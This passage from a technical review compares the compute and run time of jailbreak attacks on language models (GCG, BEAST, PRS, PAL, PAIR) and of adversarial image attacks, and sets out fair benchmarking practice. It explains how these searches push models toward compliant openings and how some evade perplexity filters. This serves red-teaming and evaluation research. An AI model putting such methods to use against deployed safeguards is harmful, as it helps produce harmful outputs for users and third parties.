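3. It draws 512 candidates from the shortlist, each with one token replaced.
4. It runs the model on all 512 and continues from the one with the lowest loss.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 640,000 possible single-token replacements. The attack uses the gradient to narrow these to 5,120, then tests a tenth of them. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) describes each step as a gradient-based filter followed by a selection, so another kind of filter could replace the gradient.

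Computing the gradient takes the equivalent of at most three forward passes, while testing the candidates takes 512. Leaving out the gradient would therefore save at most about 0.6% of the step's computation.

Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, introduced BEAST, which writes its added text one token at a time. It uses beam search, a method that keeps several partial solutions and extends them all. With a beam of 15, each step works as follows:

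1. For each of the 15 texts in the beam, the model's own probabilities supply 15 possible next tokens.
2. The attack computes the loss for all 225 extended texts.
3. It keeps the 15 with the lowest loss and goes on to the next token.

Both attacks measure progress by how likely the model is to begin its reply with a chosen opening that complies with the request. If the opening consists of the tokens t₁ to t_d, BEAST's loss is

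L = exp( −(1/d) · Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ).

GCG uses the logarithm of this quantity, which ranks candidates in the same order.

| | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient computations | 500 | 0 |
| Candidates tested per step | 512 | 225 |
| Steps in a full run | 500 | 40 |
| Candidates tested in a full run | 256,000 | About 8,800 |
| Can change earlier tokens | Yes | No |

*ADAPT* (2026) attributes BEAST's speed to using only forward passes, and points out that one pass can both score a candidate and supply the probabilities for its next token. These savings are small. Reusing the pass saves 15 of the 240 passes per step, or about 6%. BEAST is fast mainly because it tests about a thirtieth as many candidates.

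Counts of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications in a computation, show a similar difference. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 × 10¹⁴ per BEAST step. A full GCG run of 500 steps therefore takes about 19 times as much computation as a full BEAST run of 40 steps. However, some gradient-free attacks use more computation per step than GCG. AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that uses a language model to rewrite its candidates, takes 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per step, almost five times as many as GCG.

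### One minute on an RTX A6000

Sadasivan and colleagues tested BEAST on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. They used one NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of memory and allowed one or two minutes per request. They then generated five replies to each finished prompt and counted an attack as successful if at least one reply contained no common refusal phrases from their list.

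The researchers later added GCG to the comparison, with its usual 512 candidates per step but at most 200 steps. The table shows success rates for the six models on which both attacks ran.

| Model | No attack | BEAST, 1 minute | GCG, 1 minute | BEAST, 2 minutes | GCG, 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7% | 89% | 58% | 96% | 92% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 82% | 26% | 93% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 83% | 72% | 87% | 82% |
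| Guanaco-7B | 93% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Pythia-7B | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0% | 9% | 1% | 12% | 7% |

These models are now old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. Guanaco and Pythia refused almost nothing even without an attack, so their results don't show which attack is better. On the other four models, BEAST led at both time limits. Its lead on Vicuna-7B fell from 31 percentage points at one minute to four at two minutes, but on Vicuna-13B it was still 35 points at two minutes.

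An automatic search for refusal phrases can count a useless or evasive reply as a success. Human judges put the success rate of 50 BEAST prompts for Vicuna-7B at 96%, close to the 98% from the automatic method. This agreement supports the figures for Vicuna-7B but not necessarily those for the other models.

The paper also describes BEAST as 25 to 65 times faster than gradient-based attacks. The comparison is probably with a different attack, which the paper calls AutoDAN-2. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN-2 took 66 minutes per request and succeeded on 70%, about 25 times as long as a full BEAST run, which took 2.65 minutes and succeeded on 98%. BEAST's advantage over GCG on the same model was much smaller. GCG reached 92% in two minutes, and BEAST reached 89% in one.

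### Settings, memory and code

BEAST suits a short time limit. A full run of 40 tokens took 2.65 minutes, so one minute allowed only about 15 tokens, but the attack can work with a shorter text. A smaller beam also makes it faster but less successful. With a beam of three, which means nine candidates per step instead of 225, it succeeded on 66% of the requests to Vicuna-7B in ten seconds.

GCG's usual settings suit a long run. If its steps take 1.5 times as long as BEAST's, as the FLOP counts suggest, GCG can complete only about ten in one minute. Testing 128 candidates per step instead of 512 would allow almost four times as many steps, though each would choose a somewhat worse replacement. The 2024 test therefore compared BEAST with a version of GCG that had not been tuned for speed.

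Limited memory can also slow an attack, because the attack has to process its candidates in several batches if they do not all fit on the card at once. Computing gradients takes extra memory, as it did in the diffusion attacks. Sadasivan and colleagues had to reduce AutoDAN-2's batch size to 400 to fit it into 48 GB, whereas BEAST also runs on a 24 GB card in slightly over a minute. It is unknown how much memory limits slowed GCG in this test.

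Run time also depends on the quality of the code. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran two implementations of GCG on Gemma-3-12B with identical settings, also on an RTX A6000. Their own took about 60 minutes for 500 steps, while nanoGCG, a popular alternative, took about 149 minutes and reached nearly the same loss. They attribute the difference to engineering details, such as how often nanoGCG clears the GPU's memory cache. If better code had doubled GCG's speed in the 2024 test, GCG would have reached 92% on Vicuna-7B within one minute, slightly above BEAST's 89%. On Vicuna-13B, BEAST would still have led by 82% to 58%.

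### Counting operations on ten models

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) compare attacks by FLOPs, which do not depend on the graphics card. They estimate a forward pass at 2 · k · d operations, where k is the number of input and output tokens and d is the number of parameters. For 100 tokens and seven billion parameters, that is 1.4 × 10¹² operations. They count a backward pass as two forward passes.

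The comparison included GCG, BEAST and Prompt Random Search (PRS), a random search over tokens with up to 100,000 steps. BEAST ran without a time limit. The table shows success rates on 300 requests.

| Model | GCG | BEAST | PRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 36% | 3% | 82% |
| Llama2-13b | 28% | 8% | 96% |
| Llama3-8b | 9% | 2% | 95% |
| Llama3.1-8b | 10% | 5% | 97% |
| Llama3.2-1b | 1% | 14% | 95% |
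| Llama3.2-3b | 24% | 14% | 94% |
| Gemma-7b | 14% | 0% | 46% |
| Gemma2-2b | 32% | 10% | 94% |
| Starling-7b | 61% | 16% | 96% |
| Vicuna-13b | 70% | 32% | 98% |
| Average | 28% | 10% | 89% |

GCG did better than BEAST on nine of the ten models. BEAST's 32% on Vicuna-13B is far below the 93% it reached in two minutes in the earlier test. The later test was stricter because a separate language model judged whether each reply was actually harmful and relevant, and because every model received safety instructions before the request. The requests were different too, so the table does not show which change mattered most.

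BEAST may still need less computation per success. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG succeeded twice as often, but a full run takes about 19 times as many FLOPs. Dividing computation by success rate gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per success for BEAST and up to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ for GCG, whose figure is an upper bound because it can stop early. BEAST is therefore more efficient on requests that are easy to attack, but GCG also succeeds on some that BEAST cannot break.

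Boreiko and colleagues also tested a filter that rejects text with unusual word combinations. The filter hardly affected BEAST, which produces more natural text by taking its tokens from the model's own predictions, but cut GCG's success rate to at most 3% on every model and PRS's to zero. BEAST lost this advantage when the attacks considered only candidates that would pass the filter. Average success was then 82% for PRS, 24% for GCG and 10% for BEAST.

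### How much random search owes to its starting point

PRS had both the highest success rate and the best ratio of success to computation. On the first 50 requests to Llama2-7b, it succeeded on 90% with a median of 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, roughly a fifth of what a full GCG run uses on a model of similar size. But PRS places the request in a long, handwritten template and starts from ready-made added text, while GCG and BEAST only add tokens to the bare request.

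The FLOP count leaves out the work that went into the template. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that, by this measure, an attack that looked up finished jailbreaks in a table would count as zero FLOPs. They also expect developers to patch known templates, which would make such an attack short-lived.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the same template with MAC, a gradient-based variant of GCG, on Gemma-3-12B. Every text made with the template scored above 60% on requests the attack had not used. Further tests showed that this success came mainly from the template rather than the search. PRS's 89% is therefore weak evidence that random search beats gradients. In their comparison of 14 attacks, random search with no template and a random-token start ranked below GCG.

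*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) presents RAILS, a newer gradient-free attack that also needs no handwritten template. The paper gives two reasons other than speed for avoiding gradients. GCG cannot run on a model that exposes only its output scores, and it depends on how one model divides text into tokens, which makes it hard to attack several different models at once.

### Newer models and faster versions of GCG

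Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 attacks on four newer models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B. They ran each attack on 15 requests per model, three times each, with a limit of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per run, about as many as one original GCG run uses. They ranked the attacks by the lowest loss each reached and averaged the ranks. The resulting order closely matched the order by jailbreak success.

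The table shows the four attacks with published average ranks. The third column gives an estimate of how many steps each attack could take with the computation that one GCG step uses, counting only gradients and candidate tests.

| Attack | Candidates per step | Steps for the price of one GCG step | Uses gradients | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 128 | 4 | Yes | About 3 |
| MAC | 256 | 2 | Yes | About 3.5 |
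| GCG | 512 | 1 | Yes | About 4.5 |
| RAL | 32 | 16 | No | About 5 |

Differences of more than 1.48 ranks are statistically significant, so PAL is significantly better than GCG. GCG and RAL are about equal. PAL makes several small changes to GCG, including using fewer candidates. MAC also halves the number of candidates and adds momentum, combining the current gradient with earlier ones.

RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient. It is the best gradient-free attack in the comparison and matches GCG, probably because it runs many steps that each take little compute, which makes up for the lack of guidance. But PAL's lead over RAL is significant, so the gradient still helps once each step tests fewer candidates. The result also extends beyond jailbreaks. In a second test, the attacks altered passages so that a search system would rank them highly, and PAL, MAC and GCG took the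 first three places.

BEAST ranked near the bottom, but it used less than a tenth of the permitted computation. It stops after its last token and never revises earlier ones, so it can't use a larger budget without a longer text or a wider beam. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore also ranked the attacks at smaller budgets, down to 10¹⁶ FLOPs. BEAST ranked higher at these budgets because it lowers the loss quickly at first, but it stayed behind PAL, MAC and RAL. Ben-Tov and Sharif don't list GCG among the attacks that stayed ahead, so BEAST may have overtaken it at small budgets, as it did in the 2024 test.

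PAL ranked first at every budget. However, 10¹⁶ FLOPs is slightly more compute than a full BEAST run uses on an eight-billion-parameter model, and an RTX A6000 performs only about a third of that in one minute. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether PAL would also beat BEAST within the original one-minute limit.

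## How to measure and report run time fairly

Published comparisons of gradient-free and gradient-based attacks hold different conditions equal, so their times do not fit into a single ranking.

| Comparison | Unit of cost | Same for both attacks | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool and AdvCF | Seconds per image | Card, classifier, photographs | 500 trials or 100 steps |
| ColorFool and ACE | Seconds per image | Classifier, photographs | Default settings; some times may come from an older test |
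| GLoFool and NCF | Iterations | Classifiers, photographs | Budget and size of the colour change |
| SPSA and PGD | Model evaluations | Model, size limit | 819,200 evaluations or 2,000 |
| Linear-region attack and PGD | Hours for 500 images | Card, network, images | All size limits or one |
| BEAST and GCG | Success within one or two minutes | Card, models, time limit | GCG's settings suited a longer run |

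Only the test of BEAST and GCG gave both attacks the same amount of time. In the other tests, part of the difference in run time comes from the budgets the researchers chose.

### Choosing a unit of cost

| Unit | What it captures | What it leaves out | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials or iterations | Progress of one algorithm | The work in each trial | Tuning a single attack |
| Queries | How often the target answers | All work on the attacker's own machine | An attacker on a remote service |
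| Forward and backward passes | Computation in the attacked model | Image processing, other networks, parallel work | A developer comparing attacks on one model |
| Floating-point operations | Arithmetic in every network involved | Idle hardware, memory limits, work on the CPU | Comparisons across cards and model sizes |
| Seconds | Everything that happens on one machine | How much is due to the machine and the code | A developer with limited computing time |
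| Money | Query fees and hardware rental | The risk of detection | Anyone with a fixed budget |

For an attacker on a remote service, queries usually matter most. Suppose a service charges $1 per 1,000 queries and a graphics card rents for $2 an hour. An attack that sends 500 queries and keeps the card busy for 40 seconds costs 50 cents in fees and about 2 cents in rental. Halving its run time would save about one cent, while halving its queries would save 25. Queries also carry a risk of detection, which neither run time nor dollar cost measures. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a system's owner can see an attacker's queries, which look very different from ordinary use, and that simple detection methods can stop some attacks before they start.

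A fair comparison needs to define what counts as a query. *Fair ASR* (2026), a comparison of jailbreaks under shared limits, counts every separate response from the attacked model, including refusals and responses from warm-up runs. A batch of ten responses counts as ten queries. It logs calls to helper models separately, so work moved to another network is still recorded.

A developer who owns the model pays no query fees and cares more about computation. Comparing attacks by run time instead of number of queries can reverse their ranking. Suya and colleagues compared two attacks on Inception-v3 that see only its predicted label. BayesOpt fits a statistical model to past answers and uses it to choose each query, while RayS uses a much simpler search. BayesOpt succeeded more often with few queries, but RayS succeeded far more often within the same local run time.

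Image size can also change which attack is faster. In tests with full access to the model, *GreedyPixel* was faster than the gradient-based attack APGD on CIFAR-10 but slower on ImageNet. *GreedyPixel* works through an image pixel by pixel, and a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) uses floating-point operations to compare GCG with two gradient-free jailbreaks, PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, and JailBroken, which uses ready-made templates. On an eight-billion-parameter model without safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every request within ten steps, so comparing success rates at that point would have shown no difference between them. But to reach 50% success, GCG needed an average of 59 trillion operations per request, compared with 11 trillion for PAIR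 and 9 trillion for JailBroken.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that ranking attacks by operation count also ranks them by time, energy and money, because each can be calculated by multiplying the operation count by a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract. This is true only if the factor is the same for both attacks. An attack that tests 50 candidates at once uses more of a graphics card's capacity than one that takes 50 steps in a row, so it finishes the same number of operations sooner.

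It also helps to separate the computation used to find a prompt from the computation used to sample responses. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing language models, records the two separately. GCG uses most of its computation to find a prompt and then needs few responses. Best-of-N uses almost none on the prompt and a lot on responses, because it keeps sampling until one is harmful.

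### Why the same graphics card is not enough

Two attacks can use the same GPU very differently. Changing only the batch size made AdvCF twelve times as fast per image on a P100. A fair report therefore gives two run times. One is the time for a single image with nothing else running, which matters to someone who needs one result quickly. The other is the time per image at each attack's best batch size, which matters to someone with a large collection of images.

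Batching can also cancel the benefit of early stopping. If an attack fails on 10% of images and a batch holds 25, the chance that at least one image in the batch uses the full budget is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. Unless the code replaces finished images with new ones, nearly every batch takes as long as a failed attack. Both attacks should also follow the same stopping rule. A gradient-based attack can check the label with almost no extra computation, because each step already includes a forward pass.

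A faster GPU does not speed up work done on the CPU, which may include ColorFool's colour conversion. Timing segmentation, image processing, copying and classification separately can show which step is the bottleneck. If colour conversion takes most of the time, the measured run time reflects the speed of that code more than the speed of random search.

One-off run time, such as training, should be reported separately because the time it adds per image depends on how many images are attacked. MCGAttack's 19.3 hours of training add 69 seconds per image over 1,000 images but only 0.7 seconds over 100,000. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), which covers attacks on networks that classify linked data such as citations, splits run time into training a surrogate, preparing the attack and running it.

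The same benchmark reports memory, which limits batch size. Gradient-based attacks reached peaks above 400 MB, while the lightest attack stayed below 40 MB.

Numerical precision affects both an attack's speed and its success rate. Many graphics cards calculate faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, and some software lowers the precision automatically on newer cards. Lower precision can round PGD's gradient to zero and hide the small improvements that an iterative random search relies on. Both attacks should use the same precision. The tester should then save every successful image with ordinary 8-bit colour values and check it again at full precision, since some may no longer succeed.

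### Timing a graphics card correctly

A program on the CPU sends operations to the graphics card and continues without waiting for the results. If it stops the clock right after sending the last operation, the card may still have much of the work to do. The program must therefore wait for the card to finish before stopping the clock, which is called synchronisation. In the machine-learning library PyTorch, the command is `torch.cuda.synchronize()`.

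This mistake affects some attacks more than others. A random search that stops at the first success has to read the label after every trial, which forces the program to wait for the GPU. BIM with a fixed number of steps doesn't need to read anything until the end. Timing without synchronisation can therefore be nearly right for the random search but far too short for BIM.

The first run on a card is usually slower than later ones, because the software loads its code, reserves memory and sometimes tries several ways of computing each layer. In a test on ten images, this warm-up can distort the average noticeably. A sound procedure looks like this:

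1. Run each attack on a few images and discard the times.
2. Wait for the card to finish all earlier work, then start the clock.
3. Run the whole attack, including segmentation, colour conversion and copying.
4. Wait for the card again, then stop the clock.
5. Alternate between the attacks, so that a hot card or a background job doesn't slow down only one of them.

Suya and colleagues ran only one experiment at a time on their machine, which took longer but kept other jobs from affecting the measured run times. They also gave every transfer attack a batch size of five, small enough for the attack that needed the most memory to fit on the GPU. This makes the conditions equal, but it may slow attacks that could have used larger batches.

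### What AttackBench measured

AttackBench is the largest attempt so far to compare gradient-based attacks under one budget. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. Each attack could use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

The benchmark enforces this limit by wrapping the model in a counter that records every pass, so the attack's code doesn't have to change. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no more progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found so far, because some attacks return their last image even when an earlier one was better.

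Cinà and colleagues rank the attacks by a measure called optimality. For each attack, they plot the model's accuracy against the permitted size of the change and take the area A under the curve. A stronger attack lowers the curve and makes A smaller. They then build an ideal attack from the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image, and call the area under its curve A*. The optimality is

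ξ = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack and ε₀ is the size at which the ideal attack brings accuracy to zero. If ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 2, A* = 0.6 and A = 0.72, then ξ = 1.08/1.2, or 90%. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%.

Optimality does not include run time, which Cinà and colleagues list separately. They measured run time on V100 GPUs in a shared cluster. The next table shows five implementations of PGD with a limit on the largest change to any pixel, all run on the same undefended CIFAR-10 network.

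| Library | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 1,000 | 990 | 261 | 96.9% |
| TorchAttacks | 1,000 | 990 | 696 | 88.6% |
| DeepRobust | 1,010 | 990 | 707 | 86.0% |
| Foolbox | 1,000 | 990 | 727 | 95.4% |
| ART | 1,010 | 980 | 799 | 77.4% |

Among five programs that implement the same gradient-based method, the slowest took three times as long as the fastest for almost the same number of passes. On a much smaller network, four of the programs took 10 to 13 times as long as the fifth, AdvLib. This gap between implementations of one method is as large as many of the reported gaps between gradient-free and gradient-based attacks.

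The gap likely comes from how the libraries handle batches. AttackBench runs PGD repeatedly with different size limits to find the smallest one that works for each image. Only AdvLib accepts a separate limit for every image in a batch. The other libraries probably had to split the batches, which leaves the GPU partly idle. In a test with one image at a time, the gap almost disappeared, with PGD from AdvLib taking 10.0 seconds and the nearly identical BIM from Foolbox taking 10.2.

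Default settings caused even larger differences in strength. ART's version of APGD starts from five random points, while the original code starts from one, so ART's version used up its budget before it had tried smaller changes. With a limit on the sum of all changes, its optimality on CIFAR-10 was 26%, compared with 91% for the original. On ImageNet, with a Euclidean limit, the original scored 36% and AdvLib's version, which uses a different loss, scored 96%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a later summary of the benchmark, advises researchers to inspect an attack's code before relying on it.

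AttackBench gives forward and backward passes equal weight, which seems reasonable given its timings on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. The B&B attack, which failed early in this test, made 634 forward passes and no backward passes in 97 seconds, or 0.15 seconds per pass. AdvLib's PGD took 0.13 seconds per pass, and half of its passes were backward. The comparison is rough, since B&B also does other work between passes, but it fits the estimate that a gradient step takes about as long as two forward passes.

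Cinà and colleagues leave gradient-free attacks to future work. Their budget would allow a random search 2,000 trials or a gradient-based attack 1,000 steps, which is fair if each trial needs little image processing. However, their optimality measure would not work for ColorFool, because the size of a colour change is a poor indicator of whether the picture looks natural.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) question whether every attack should get the same budget. Some attacks rarely improve their results after 100 or 200 passes, so giving each of them 1,000 wastes computation. Their method shares one total budget among several attacks and repeatedly allocates passes where optimality rises most per additional pass. Under a Euclidean limit, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defended models with 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. A developer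 who wants the most reliable result for a given amount of computation may therefore do better with a mixture of attacks than with the winner of any pairwise comparison.

### Equal time and equal knowledge

Suya and colleagues argue that attacks should get equal time instead of equal iterations, because an attacker cares about succeeding within the time available. They tested this on transfer attacks that used four surrogate models and aimed to make DenseNet201 predict a particular wrong label. Each attack had 30 minutes per batch of five images.

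After 100 iterations, SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM, another variant of the I-FGSM attack. But MIDI-FGSM runs almost twice as fast, and it was ahead when both attacks were given equal time. At the customary limit of 40 iterations, MIDI-FGSM would have looked almost useless, with a success rate below 20%. With more iterations, its success rate rose to nearly 80%, in less time than a third attack, Admix-FGSM, took to finish 40 iterations.

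These tests also show that stopping an attack at its first success on the surrogates saves time but can make it transfer poorly. The images fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but their success on DenseNet201 kept rising long afterwards. Against one adversarially trained network, however, success peaked after about ten iterations, even though the loss on the surrogates kept improving.

Comparing attacks at equal run time is fair only if they have access to the same information. In one test, Square Attack needed 2,317 queries per image on average, and ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate models, needed 1,242. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same surrogates. Their version first tries images that fool the surrogates and runs Square Attack only if those fail. It needed 117 queries, so the apparent advantage of ODS-RGF came from its extra information.

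Suya and colleagues also recommend difficult tests, such as adversarially trained models and tight limits on perturbation size. When every attack succeeds on nearly every image, the attacks differ in little except speed. Against one adversarially trained model, the success rates of the best and worst attacks in their test differed by about 30 percentage points.

### Success against time

A curve S(t), the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds within t seconds, describes an attack under every time budget, while a single time and success rate describe it under only one. An equal-time comparison reads two curves at the same t, for example to see which attack has succeeded on more images after ten seconds. An equal-success comparison reads them at the same success rate, for example to see how long each attack takes to succeed on half of the images. If an attack never reaches that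 rate, its time should appear as "not reached". Ehghaghi and colleagues record it as infinite.

Two attacks' success curves can cross, so it helps to report both the compute needed to reach a given success rate and the success rate after a given number of steps. On a seven-billion-parameter model, JailBroken reached 50% success with 23 trillion operations, while PAIR needed 39 trillion. After ten steps, PAIR had succeeded on 97% of requests and JailBroken on 94%, so JailBroken is the better choice for a small compute budget and PAIR for a large one.

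The choice of budget can reverse which attack appears stronger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the jailbreak DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, while an attack that rewrites its prompts reached 64% with five series of up to five attempts. With five responses for DeepInception and one series for the rewriting attack, the rates were 66% and 16%. Giving both attacks the same number of responses would still not have equalized their computation, because the rewriting attack also calls other models.

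The curve also gives the right average for an attack that stops at its first success. With a limit of T seconds, the mean time per image is

∫₀ᵀ (1 − S(t)) dt,

the area above the curve. At every moment, 1 − S(t) is the share of images still under attack, so failures automatically count as T seconds. An average over successes alone made GLoFool's filters look faster than they were. *STROKE* (2026), a black-box attack that covers small parts of an image, follows the better practice. It counts each failure as the full query limit, reports the averages for successes separately, and gives run time in seconds per evaluated image.

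Attacks whose schedules depend on the budget, such as ColorFool and Square Attack, need a separate run for each budget on the curve, because the first 500 trials of a 1,500-trial run differ from a 500-trial run. For the largest budget, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations to check whether success still rises, which would mean the attack had not finished.

Random attacks also need several seeds, the numbers that fix the sequence of random draws. Ehghaghi and colleagues used ten and reported 95% confidence intervals. Repeating the attack on the same images does not remove the uncertainty from the choice of images. For a success rate p on n images, that margin is about

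1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n ).

The 95% margin of error for a success rate of 90% is 5.9 percentage points with 100 images and 1.9 points with 1,000. Running both attacks on the same images makes the comparison more precise, especially if the report includes the number of images on which only one attack succeeded.

### Which images count as successes

Carlini and colleagues note that papers disagree on whether the model must classify the original image correctly for an altered version to count as an adversarial example. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 photographs right, and an attack makes it misclassify 600 of those 800. The attack also changes the label of 180 of the 200 photographs that were already wrong, always to another wrong label. The same run then has three possible success rates:

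| Definition of success | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer becomes wrong | 600 of 800 | 75% |
| The predicted label changes | 780 of 1,000 | 78% |
| The answer after the attack is wrong | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |

Under the last definition, an attack can score well without doing anything. In AttackBench's results for one CIFAR-10 model with a certified defence, the TorchAttacks version of APGD has a success rate of 61% after one forward pass, no backward passes and almost no time. The successes must be images that the model already got wrong.

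The definition also affects the reported run time. If an attack stops immediately on the 200 misclassified photographs and takes 30 seconds on each of the others, the average over all 1,000 is 24 seconds. The clearest method is to attack only correctly classified images and report the model's accuracy on unattacked images. When a test covers several target models, Suya and colleagues use only images that all of them classify correctly, so that every success rate has the same denominator. These images may be harder to attack than average, since every model recognises them.

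### A model results table

All the numbers below are invented. They describe a random recolouring attack and a gradient-based colour filter, tested on 1,000 photographs. The classifier labels 800 of these correctly, and both attacks run only on those 800. They process one image at a time, except where marked in the table, and stop on each image at the first success. A random trial takes 0.05 seconds and a gradient step takes 0.1 seconds. The random attack's results come from the first of five seeds. A real table would also list the GPU, CPU, software versions, numerical precision, image size and source of the code.

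The random attack takes 1.5 times as long as the gradient-based one when run time is averaged over successful attacks only, 2.9 times as long when it is averaged over all attacked images, and 3.8 times as long when total run time, including failures, is divided by the number of successes. A report that gave only one of these ratios could make the gap look small or large even if every measurement were correct.

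| Measure | Random recolouring | Gradient-based colour filter |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the classifier | Predicted label | Weights |
| Budget per image | 500 trials | 100 steps |
| Success rate | 70.0% (560 of 800) | 90.0% (720 of 800) |
| Margin from the choice of images (95%) | ±3.2 points | ±2.1 points |
| Range over five seeds | 69.1% to 70.9% | No random draws |
| Images that only this attack fooled | 24 | 184 |
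| Success within 1 second | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Success within 5 seconds | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Success within 10 seconds | 62.5% | 90.0% |
| Time to reach 50% success | 5.0 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Mean passes per attacked image | 206 forward | 37 forward, 37 backward |
| Set-up per image, included in all times | 0.5 seconds (segmentation) | None |
| Mean time, successes only | 4.5 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
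| Mean time, all attacked images | 10.8 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Total time divided by successes | 15.4 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Mean time per image in batches | 1.5 seconds (50 candidates) | 0.4 seconds (25 images) |
| Peak memory, one image at a time | 1.2 GB | 2.5 GB |
| Chosen as more natural by human judges | 40% | 60% |
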